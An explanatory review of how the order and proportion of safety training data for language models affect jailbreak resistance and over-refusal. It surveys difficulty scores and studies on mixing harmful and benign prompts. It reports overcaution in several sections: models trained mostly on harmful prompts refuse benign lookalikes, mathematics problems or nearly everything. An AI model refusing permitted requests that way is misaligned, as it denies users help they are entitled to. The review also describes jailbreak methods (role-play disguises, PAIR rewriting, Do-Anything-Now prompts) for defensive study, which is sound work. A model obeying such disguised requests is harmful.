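# Ordering and mixing safety training data by difficulty

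## What order and proportion mean in safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and be honest about what it knows. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The safety training data consists of prompts, usually with answers, that vary widely in difficulty. Some prompts ask for something harmful outright. Others hide the same request inside a story or role-play (a "jailbreak"), and some only look like jailbreaks and deserve an ordinary answer. The developer has to decide how much of each kind to include (proportion) and when to train on it (order). Researchers have reported gains from both decisions, but it is harder to tell which one produced a given gain because experiments often change several things at once.

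### How a model learns from the examples

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example pairs a prompt with one target answer, and training raises the probability the model gives to each successive word of that answer. The target is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful reply if it is benign. SFT shows the model only what to say, without any examples of answers marked as bad.

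Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, does use bad answers. Its examples are preference pairs: a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. In safety work the preferred answer is normally the safe one. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

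Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model after SFT. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method resists drift away from the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair. If training then doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β at 0.1, a common setting. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round, measured against the reference, have the most influence on its updates. Some curriculum methods swap in a newer reference model partway through training, which returns both fractions to 1 and gives the model room to move further. This is a change to the training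 method, separate from the order of the examples.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies only prompts, so order and proportion are properties of the prompt list. The model writes its own answers to each prompt, a scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-reward answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift from a reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from this penalised objective. The scoring criteria depend on the prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) scored answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless prompts for how well they did the task.

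Developers now also train models to give safe answers other than a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained its o3 model with refusals but moved GPT-5 Thinking to "safe-completions", which aim for a safe output instead of a decision to refuse or comply. Much of the public research on order and proportion still focuses on the choice between refusing and complying.

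### Four kinds of prompt

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a public training set built by a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It sorts prompts by whether the request is harmful and whether it is disguised. The examples below paraphrase the team's. They and many others call plain (undisguised) prompts "vanilla".

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
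| **Plain** | A request for a list of undercover operatives working abroad | A question about avoiding bacteria when preparing raw sushi |
| **Adversarial** | A request to fill in a named patient's therapy records, framed as memory research to which she has consented | A question about why left-handed people face bias at work, framed in coded language with a suggestion to ignore existing protocols |

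The team generated WildJailbreak's plain prompts with GPT-4. To make the adversarial prompts, they had a language model rewrite plain ones, both harmful and benign, using jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations between users and chatbots. The harmful and benign adversarial prompts therefore look similar on the surface but differ in what the user wants. For the adversarial harmful prompts, the team reused the refusals written for the plain versions. The dataset contains about 50,000 plain harmful prompts, 50,000 plain benign ones, 83,000 adversarial harmful ones and 79,000 adversarial benign ones. About half of all the prompts are harmful, and about 62% are adversarial.

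### Two error rates

A safety-trained model can fail in two ways, each with its own measure. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the share of benign test prompts that the model refuses. Lower values are better for both measures.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model that answers everything, including harmful requests, has the opposite scores. Each looks perfect if only one of the two rates is measured. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, gives the example of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which is harmless but completely useless. Anthropic's previous assistant had a milder form of this problem. It often gave evasive answers, which the paper attributes to crowdworkers rewarding evasiveness when they rated its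 replies.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes something close to the extreme case, training a small model, Qwen3-4B, by RL with a reward only for safety. In the mode without extended reasoning, one automatic judge rated 100% of the trained model's answers safe and another 99.7%, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, and the report does not state which of them the refusal rate covers. If it covers all of them, the model must have refused at least 135 of the benign prompts. Scores on mathematics, coding and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only safety and general ability could have missed the rise in refusals. Training with a second reward, which also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, gave a refusal rate of 5.3%, with 98.1% of answers rated safe by one judge and 86.5% by the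 other.

### Four choices that studies change together

A developer makes four separate choices about the data in any training run. Selection is which examples to use, and quantity is how many the model trains on, counting repeats. Proportion, or the mixing ratio, is the share of those examples that belongs to one kind. Order is the sequence in which the model trains on them.

Take a toy set of 100 examples, 25 from each cell of the grid, and four runs that use all of them.

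| Run | Harmful examples shown | Benign examples shown | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 plain, then 50 adversarial |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 adversarial, then 50 plain |
| C | 100 | 100 | Random |
| D | 150 | 50 | Random |

Runs A and B show every example once and differ only in order. Run C shows every example twice. Run D shows each harmful example three times and each benign one once. Runs C and D both total 200 showings of the same 100 examples, so they differ only in proportion. A developer who raised the harmful share by adding new harmful examples would also change selection and quantity.

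Published comparisons seldom change only one thing at a time. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sorted adversarial harmful prompts from hardest to easiest, by how often the model they meant to train gave harmful answers to them. They compared training on this list with training on a shuffled one, measuring each run at its halfway point. By then the model on the sorted list had seen only the hardest half of the prompts and the model on the shuffled list a random half, so the order determined which prompts each model had seen. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a test of selection, but a reader who saw only "hardest first" against "random" could easily mistake it for a test of order. In further runs they alternated the same harmful prompts with adversarial benign ones, which raised the benign share from zero to a half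 and also doubled the number of examples.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sort preference pairs from easy to hard and split them into three stages, with a new reference model at each stage. Within a stage, they draw training batches from a pool that begins with the easiest pairs and grows until it holds them all. Their baseline, standard DPO, shuffles the pairs and keeps one reference model. The two methods therefore differ in order, staging and reference model, and Kumar and colleagues also ran intermediate versions to separate the effects of these changes. The growing pool also affects proportion, because easy pairs are available for longer than hard ones while the number of training steps is generally the same as in the baseline. If draws from the pool are uniform, their formula for its growth gives the easiest quarter of a stage's pairs about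 44% of the draws and the hardest quarter about 6%.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small pretrained models (one billion parameters each) the same SFT and DPO twice, changing only the random order of the data. They then tried about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on all 150 resulting models. The order had little effect on which prompts got past a model's refusals. The rates for individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models that shared a pretrained base. Order had more effect on how often a model failed overall, accounting for 19% of the variance between models (interval 11% to 37%). The study didn't test a deliberate order, but it shows that random differences in order change the overall failure rate somewhat, so a single sorted run that beats a single shuffled run is weak evidence for sorting.

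### Where the idea of a curriculum came from

In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named and formally defined the deliberate use of order in training. They traced the idea to animal training, where trainers build up a behaviour in small steps, and to Elman's 1993 experiments, in which a neural network learned a simple grammar after "starting small". Other researchers had seriously questioned Elman's conclusions by 1999, and the 2009 paper aimed partly to find out when such a strategy helps.

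The original definition of a curriculum gives every training example a weight between 0 and 1. Early in training, only the easy examples carry much weight. The weights may rise but never fall, the mix of examples grows more varied, and by the end every example has weight 1, so the model trains on the full set. Easy examples therefore stay in the mix after hard ones are added, and the model sees them more often over the whole run. A curriculum in this sense changes both the order and the proportion of examples. In looser common usage, a curriculum is any schedule that shows easier examples before harder ones, and an anti-curriculum is the reverse.

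In the best-known experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in small grey images. The easy set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network trained on the easy set up to a switching point and then on the full range of shapes, for at most 256 passes through the data. Switching at pass 128, the latest point they tried, gave the lowest test error. Because the curriculum network had trained on more examples than the network it was compared with, they also trained a network on both sets together without a curriculum, and it still did significantly worse. A second experiment, on Wikipedia text, started with the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 more on each pass. The gain was statistically significant but small, with an average error score of 2.78 against 2.83 without the curriculum.

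They suggested that easy examples give a smoothed version of the problem, which steers the network towards a better solution before harder examples add detail. They also thought a learner might waste less time on examples it was not yet ready for. Either could hold for safety training, though safety differs from shape recognition in ways that could matter. Researchers have now tested easy-to-hard schedules against random order in safety training.

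In the shapes experiment, the test images came from the same source as the final training images, but a deployed language model faces people who change their prompts when earlier ones fail. Some of the attacks in Kumar and colleagues' tests imitate this, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a jailbreak over up to ten rounds, using the target's previous refusal each time. Such prompts do not exist until training is over, so nobody can score them for difficulty or schedule them in advance. Even if a curriculum ends on the hardest examples in the training set, those may be much easier than the prompts an attacker will find.

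A language model can also get every hard harmful example right by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak. Shape recognition has no such shortcut, because a network that calls every difficult image a triangle gets most of them wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can be easier to learn than a response that fits each prompt. When they ran RL on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly levelled off, the answers became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports the same tendency under SFT. A model whose safety data was all harmful refused 54.4% of adversarial benign prompts, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on all four kinds of data. On plain benign prompts the rates were 10.0% and 8.8%, so an over-refusal test using only plain prompts would have missed nearly all of the increase.

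## Scoring how difficult a safety example is

To sort or mix training data by difficulty, a developer needs a difficulty score for each example. Some scores measure how often the model answers a prompt badly, while others measure how hard it is to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one in a preference pair. Some scores take far more resources to compute than others, and different scores can mark different examples as hard.

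### Scores for a prompt

The simplest way to score difficulty is by prompt type, counting plain prompts as easy and adversarial ones as hard. Datasets such as WildJailbreak already label prompts this way, but the label is a crude guide because a model can fail on some adversarial prompts far more often than on others. Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training. None of the 64 answers was harmful for 2,607 of the prompts, while all 64 were harmful for 5 prompts.

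Their own score, harmful rate, comes from those samples. Three safety classifiers (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3) label each answer, and an answer counts as harmful if at least two of the labels are "harmful". The majority vote limits the effect of any one classifier's errors on long role-play prompts. For *K* sampled answers *r*₁ to *r*_K to a prompt *p*,

$$\text{hr}(p)=\frac{\text{number of answers } r_i \text{ that the majority labels harmful}}{K}$$

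Gupta and colleagues used only the 2,388 prompts with a failure rate strictly between 0% and 100%. The method trains the model on its own safe answers to correct its failures, but prompts at 0% produced no failures and prompts at 100% produced no safe answers. The upper limit comes from this method and has little to do with difficulty. They suggest that a stronger model could write safe answers for the prompts that always fail. Of the usable prompts, 52% had a failure rate below 10%, and fewer than 5% had a rate of 80% or more.

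Even 64 answers give only a rough estimate. A prompt with a true rate of 10% will typically score between 6% and 14%, so the order among low-scoring prompts is partly luck. A prompt with a true rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no harmful answer in 64 tries, which would put it among the prompts that never fail.

Harmful rate does not apply to benign prompts, where the equivalent score would be the share of answers that are refusals. Gupta and colleagues sampled four answers to each adversarial benign prompt but used them only to drop prompts that drew four refusals. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time overall, and about 9% of the prompts drew four refusals. If every prompt had been equally likely to draw a refusal, only about one in a thousand would have drawn four. Refusals must therefore cluster on a minority of prompts, and about half of all refusals came from prompts that the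 filter removed. The resulting benign set lacks the prompts on which the model over-refuses most.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score instead of a harmful-or-not label. Its models reason in writing before answering, and a language model grades each attempt on four points: whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers constructive advice. A prompt's difficulty is 1 minus the average combined grade. A safe but unhelpful refusal lowers the grade, so a prompt can count as difficult even if the model never answers it harmfully. Graded scores may also need fewer samples. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) scores general prompts in a similar way, by averaging the reward over several answers, and reports that 10 answers gave nearly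 the same distribution as 20.

### Scores for a preference pair

Many preference datasets include a quality rating for each answer, from a person or a language model. The rating gap is the preferred answer's rating minus the rejected answer's, and a small gap marks a hard pair. Curri-DPO, an earlier curriculum method, ranks four answers to each prompt and pairs the best with the worst (easy), the third (medium) and the second (hard). As Kumar and colleagues point out, this compares pairs only within a prompt, so an "easy" pair from one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair from another. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, compare gaps across a whole dataset. They found a gap below 1.0 in about half the pairs of two popular datasets, and they acknowledge that the ratings may be noisy. In safety data, a single quality rating also mixes helpfulness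 with safety, so two harmful answers can have a large gap if one is better written.

Kumar and colleagues wanted a score that depended on the model and put every pair on one scale. They sample one answer *ŷ* from the model before training, then use a small sentence encoder to turn *ŷ*, the preferred answer *y*⁺ and the rejected answer *y*⁻ into vectors (*e*). The preference alignment margin is the difference between two cosine similarities:

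$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-})$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A large positive margin means the model's own answer already resembles the safe one, so the pair is easy. A small or negative margin means the pair is hard.

The encoder measures how similar texts are in topic and wording, which is only loosely related to safety. It may rate a refusal that discusses the harmful topic at length as closer to the harmful answer than to a curt refusal. It also cuts each text off at 256 tokens (word pieces), though Kumar and colleagues expect this to matter little because the safety-relevant content usually comes early. The margin has an advantage over harmful rate when a model answers most prompts harmfully. Kumar and colleagues started from models whose safety training had been removed, and these gave harmful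 answers to between 73% and 94% of the prompts in three safety tests. Many harmful rates would then be close to 1, but the margin could still distinguish between pairs.

Three further scores use the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, often called the implicit reward gap and written *g*_θ here. It is positive if training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the point in training after which this gap stays above a threshold, which they set at 0.4:

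$$\text{learned step}=\min\{t_0 : g_{\theta_t}>0.4 \text{ for all } t>t_0\}$$

Difficulty was measured on pairs held out of training, so that the order of the training data could not directly affect the measurement. Across 40 runs, with four models and ten training subsets each, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. This is good evidence that difficulty is a stable property of a pair, at least on the general chat data used in these runs.

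The learned step requires a fresh measurement after every training update, so Gao and colleagues replaced it with validation loss. They split the data in half at random, trained a DPO model on each half, and computed the loss for each pair with the model that had not seen it:

$$\text{validation loss}=-\log\sigma(g_{\hat\theta})$$

Here θ̂ is the model trained on the other half. They repeated the split three times and averaged the results. Models usually learned pairs with a higher validation loss later, with a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 between the two scores for each of the four models.

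*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) avoids the extra training by computing the gap from an existing preference-trained model and its earlier version. The loss falls steadily as the gap rises, so the pairs with the smallest gaps also have the highest losses when the same model does the scoring. Although the two groups measure difficulty in nearly the same way, Qi and colleagues train on the hardest pairs and Gao and colleagues discard them.

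The table gives the work each score would need for 10,000 examples at the original settings.

| Score | What counts as hard | Work for 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt type | The request is disguised | None, if the dataset has labels |
| Harmful rate | Many of the model's answers are harmful | 640,000 sampled answers and 1.92 million classifier labels |
| Rating gap | The two answers have similar ratings | None, if the dataset has ratings |
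| Preference alignment margin | The model's answer resembles the rejected one | 10,000 sampled answers and 30,000 text vectors |
| Learned step | The model learns the pair late | A check of every held-out pair after each training update |
| Validation loss | Models trained on other pairs give it a high loss | Six DPO runs on 5,000 pairs each, then three loss calculations per pair |
| Implicit reward gap | An existing model barely separates the answers, or prefers the rejected one | 40,000 probability calculations with two existing models |

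A difficulty score that takes little compute cannot simply replace one that takes more. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, then compared the groups on answer length and on rating gaps from GPT-4 and a reward model. The groups overlapped so much that none of these measures predicted difficulty well. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the rating gap with prompt complexity, measured by how much the predictability of the text varies across a model's sampled answers. The correlation was only 0.12 on one dataset and 0.08 on another. Both comparisons used general chat data, so it is still unclear how well the scores agree on safety data.

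### A worked example

In each of the following three invented preference pairs, the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is harmful. The similarities are for a single sampled answer, as in the method of Kumar and colleagues.

| Pair | Prompt | Harmful answers out of 64 | Harmful rate | Similarity to preferred | Similarity to rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A story in which a locksmith explains how to break into a neighbour's flat | 48 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
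| B | A phishing email, supposedly for staff training | 16 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| C | A plain request for cruel messages to send a classmate | 4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

From hardest to easiest, the order is A, B, C by harmful rate and B, C, A by margin. Pair A, which the model fails most often, is the easiest by margin.

In pair A the cause is luck, because the model gives a safe answer to this prompt a quarter of the time and the one sampled answer happened to be safe. A harmful sample might have had similarities of 0.40 and 0.75, for a margin of −0.35, which would have made A the hardest pair. Averaging the margin over several samples would mostly fix this. More samples would not fix the problem in pair B. The sampled answer there was a refusal, but it described phishing emails in detail and so shared more vocabulary with the rejected answer than with the short refusal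 that the dataset preferred.

### When bad labels look like difficulty

Preference scores also depend on the dataset labelling the right answer as preferred. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify every answer in two widely used datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) and the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs), as safe or unsafe. It classified 82.2% of the "chosen" answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the "rejected" answers in HH-RLHF as safe. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs.

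Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as effectively inverted, but their own figures point to a different fault. Subtracting the published percentages from one another gives the full breakdown:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe (inverted) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

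Truly inverted pairs are rare. In most pairs, both answers fall on the same side of the line between safe and unsafe, so a model can learn little from them about where that line is. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern among clinicians who compared AI answers to medical questions. In 46.0% of their votes, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, but it scored lower in only 4.0%.

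Both faults can make a pair look difficult. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its margin and of its implicit reward gap, so a pair that should rank among the easiest is scored as one of the hardest. If both answers are safe or both are harmful, the model's own answer may resemble them about equally, and the resulting near-zero margin also makes the pair look hard. Validation loss has a further weakness because it comes from models trained on the same labels. If a fault is common enough, those models will learn it, and the correctly labelled pairs may then have the high losses instead. Harmful rate avoids these problems because it does not use preference labels, but it is still affected by its classifiers' errors.

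The two headline percentages may be inaccurate. Kumar and colleagues checked their GPT-4o-mini judge against human labels on 200 model answers, half of which the judge had labelled safe and half unsafe. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93%, and 13 of the 14 disagreements were harmful answers it had labelled safe. If the same error rates held for HH-RLHF, the 87.2% would fall to about 76%.

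These pairs are not all mistakes, either. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which introduced that dataset, describes safety labels for individual answers that are separate from the preferences, so a chosen answer was not guaranteed to be safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that a stricter policy reversed some of those safety labels, mostly on borderline answers such as neutrally worded facts that could help someone do harm. The disagreement was over policy more than random error. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) explains that HH-RLHF has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. If the single-turn pairs came from both, many of the safe rejected answers were replies to ordinary questions. However, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, found quality issues and no clear concept of harmlessness in the dataset, which developers had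 used to train more than 200 models. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" rather than a polite refusal.

Gao and colleagues tested whether bad labels explained why the hardest pairs made their models worse. They sorted a general dataset of about 7,000 pairs by validation loss and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. This rules out most of the hardest pairs being mislabelled, but it is weak evidence against a sizeable minority being mislabelled. If 30% of those pairs had the wrong label, swapping all of them would correct that 30% and mislabel the other 70%.

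A more selective test supports their conclusion better. Flipping only the labels that a reward model flagged as wrong, on a larger dataset, raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (adjusted for answer length) from 15.1% to 15.4% for one model and from 18.2% to 19.1% for another. Even so, Gao and colleagues judged two of the three pairs with the highest loss to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for punctuation, but a rambling answer about ferry travel was labelled better than a correctly punctuated sentence. Around the 60th percentile of loss, the labels were right but the tasks needed skills such as long arithmetic or translation into Filipino. A high loss can therefore indicate a labelling error, an unusual style or a task beyond the model, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

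The flipping result may not carry over to safety data. If both answers in a pair are unsafe, swapping them still leaves an unsafe answer as the preferred one. Such pairs make up 81.9% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Flipping cannot help with them, so a developer would have to drop each pair or write a new safe answer.

### What the scores leave out

None of these scores measures how bad a failure is. A prompt that draws mild insults half the time has the same harmful rate as one that draws working instructions for a weapon half the time. Some existing work could help build a better score. PKU-SafeRLHF grades harm as minor, moderate or severe, and *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a model trained to rank answers by severity. The model ranked them more accurately than the alternatives, though mostly on pairs built the same way as its training data. A developer who weighted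 harmful rate by severity would still have to decide how many insults count as much as one set of weapon instructions.

The scores also don't measure how varied the harmful answers are. If a prompt draws 32 harmful answers, they may all repeat one mistake or be harmful in many different ways. Gupta and colleagues suggest that prompts that draw many kinds of harmful answers may expose broader weaknesses, and propose adding both severity and variety to the score.

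Difficulty for a model also differs from difficulty for a person. Most people would immediately recognize a request for a bedtime story containing a bomb recipe as a request for the recipe, yet a model may comply nearly every time. A chemistry question that divides expert reviewers has a harmful rate of 0 if the model always refuses it. Human and model difficulty are closer on general prompts. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.68 between their prompt complexity score and the average rating from three people, who judged 500 prompts on reasoning depth, specialist knowledge and ambiguity. Those criteria don't cover disguise, which makes many safety prompts hard for a model.

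A score also measures how difficult an example is for the model at one moment. Gupta et al. and Kumar et al. both computed their scores once, using the model before training. Halfway through training on the hardest prompts, the attack success rate of Gupta et al.'s 8B model on WildJailbreak's test prompts had fallen from 11.5% to 2.1%. Many prompts that were hard for the original model were probably easy by then, but they still had their original scores.

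## Setting the proportions of harmful and benign prompts

A developer sets two proportions when preparing safety training data. The safety share is the fraction of all training data that deals with safety rather than ordinary tasks such as coding or translation. The harmful share is the fraction of the safety data whose prompts ask for something harmful. Researchers have varied both since 2023, and their results seem to depend less on either share than on whether the benign prompts look like the harmful ones.

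### Removing one kind of prompt at a time

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* contains the fullest test of the four-way grid. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and for the main experiment the team drew 50,000 pairs from each of the four cells. They added these 200,000 examples to 300,000 general ones and trained Llama 2 7B, a Meta base model, for two passes over the combined data. Before training, they removed every refusal from the general data because some of its answers refused a harmful request and then complied. Further runs left out some of the four kinds of safety data. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column.

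| Safety data added | Attack success, plain | Attack success, adversarial | Attack success, other jailbreaks | Over-refusal, plain | Over-refusal, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
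| Adversarial only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

The plain attacks come from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Both adversarial columns use held-out prompts from WildJailbreak, 2,000 harmful and 250 benign. The "other jailbreaks" are Do-Anything-Now prompts, which people wrote to get chatbots to break their rules. XSTest measures plain over-refusal with 250 benign prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill weeds.

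No run removes a single kind of prompt from the full mixture, but four pairs of runs differ by exactly one kind:

- Adding plain harmful prompts to adversarial harmful ones cut plain attack success from 32.1% to 5.7%.
- Adding adversarial harmful prompts to plain harmful ones cut adversarial attack success from 58.2% to 0.2%, but adversarial over-refusal rose from 2.0% to 54.4%.
- Adding adversarial benign prompts to adversarial harmful ones brought adversarial over-refusal down from 54.8% to 2.8%. Adversarial attack success rose from 1.0% to 2.5%.
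- Adding plain benign prompts to plain harmful ones lowered plain over-refusal from 10.4% to 6.4%, a difference of only 10 prompts in XSTest.

Neither plain nor adversarial data can replace the other, although adversarial data comes closer. Training on adversarial prompts alone reduced the success rate of plain attacks from 59.1% to 20.8%, whereas training on plain prompts alone reduced the success rate of adversarial attacks only from 71.0% to 57.5%.

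Adding adversarial benign prompts also lowered attack success on the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks, which did not come from the team's own pipeline, from 44.3% to 16.0%. A simple trade-off between safety and refusal would not predict this. The benign prompts may have kept the model from relying on the look of WildJailbreak's prompts, so that it had to respond to the request itself, and this may have carried over to unfamiliar disguises. Another possible explanation is the quantity of safety data. WildJailbreak has far fewer than 200,000 prompts of any one kind, so the runs on one kind could not have matched the number of distinct safety examples in the full run. The table also shows only one trained model per mixture, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

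### Why benign lookalikes matter

A model trained only on harmful prompts can score perfectly by refusing every prompt of a given form, such as role-play. A small calculation shows what benign prompts of the same form change. Suppose that a model can see only the form of a prompt, and that a share *h* of the training prompts with that form are harmful. If the model refuses them with probability *q*, and each answer counts as a single choice between refusing and complying, the average SFT loss is

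$$L(q)=-h\log q-(1-h)\log(1-q)$$

The lowest loss comes at *q* = *h*. With *h* = 1, the model refuses every time and the loss is zero, so it has nothing left to learn. With *h* = 0.9 the best possible loss is 0.33, and with *h* = 0.5 it is 0.69. The model can get below these losses only by using something other than the form, such as the content of the request. The pressure to distinguish harmful from benign requests is therefore strongest when the two are equally common within each form, as they were in the full WildJailbreak run. Gupta and colleagues also used adversarial benign prompts to teach their model to distinguish prompts that look like jailbreaks from prompts that ask for harm.

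Ordinary benign examples barely change *h*, because they rarely have the form of a harmful prompt. A model can refuse every prompt with that form, answer the rest and still score perfectly. Thousands of everyday instructions might therefore reduce over-refusal less than a few hundred benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 without refusal habits on the harmful prompts alone. Its refusal rate on the cleaned-up prompts rose from 3.6% to 100%, and it still refused 96.4% of them when they were reworded until little of the original remained.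 In another run, which gave benign examples four times the weight of harmful ones, the model refused 71.4% of the cleaned-up prompts and 45.4% of the most heavily reworded ones.

Xue and colleagues next compared two sets of benign training data. One was about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a widely used general dataset, and the other was 248 examples built from the cleaned-up prompts. The table averages their results for the Llama 3 model over five benign test sets and three harmful ones.

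| Benign data used with the harmful data | Over-refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training at all | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| About 22,000 everyday instructions | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| 248 lookalikes | 28.5% | 4.4% |

A Qwen model gave a similar result, with an over-refusal rate of 67.5% when trained with the everyday instructions and 28.5% with the lookalikes. In both cases, the lookalikes prevented far more refusals with about a ninetieth as much benign data, but attack success was three or four points higher. Form alone can't explain the Alpaca result, though, because the Llama 3 model trained with Alpaca data also refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which look nothing like a burglary request. The weighting of harmful against benign examples may have contributed. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method misses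 refusals worded differently and records them as successful attacks if the prompt was harmful.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for a narrower kind of safety training, in which Qwen3-8B learned to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. The safest model was trained only on harmful political prompts paired with refusals. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests, which were not about politics, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The apparent gain in general safety may therefore come largely from the model refusing anything that sounds risky.

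They then rewrote each harmful training prompt in two ways, once as a harmful paraphrase and once as a benign request on the same subject. On 1,539 new pairs, adding this data lowered the refusal rate from 32.94% to 4.16% for benign prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% for harmful ones. The model therefore answered about 443 more benign prompts and refused about 64 fewer harmful ones.

The answers to the benign prompts matter too. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced the outside answers to one set of benign training prompts with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with the share of harmful prompts unchanged, so models trained on mixtures with the same proportions can still behave quite differently. They suggest that outside answers pull a model away from its normal way of writing, but warn that their datasets are not matched well enough to prove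 a cause.

Even the set of harmful prompts in a mixture can change unintentionally. When the same group asked Qwen3-8B to write its own refusals, with one attempt per prompt, it failed on 19.88% of the harmful prompts. The standard recipe drops these prompts, which may well be the hardest. Up to four rounds of retries, with firmer instructions to refuse, reduced the share of prompts dropped to 0.20%.

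### Varying the harmful share in reinforcement learning

Leaving out one kind of prompt usually shrinks the training set as well. Kim and colleagues avoided this by holding the total at 2,000 prompts and training separate models on sets that were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts, with the rest harmless. They applied their method, Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS), to Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that learned to reason in writing before it answered.

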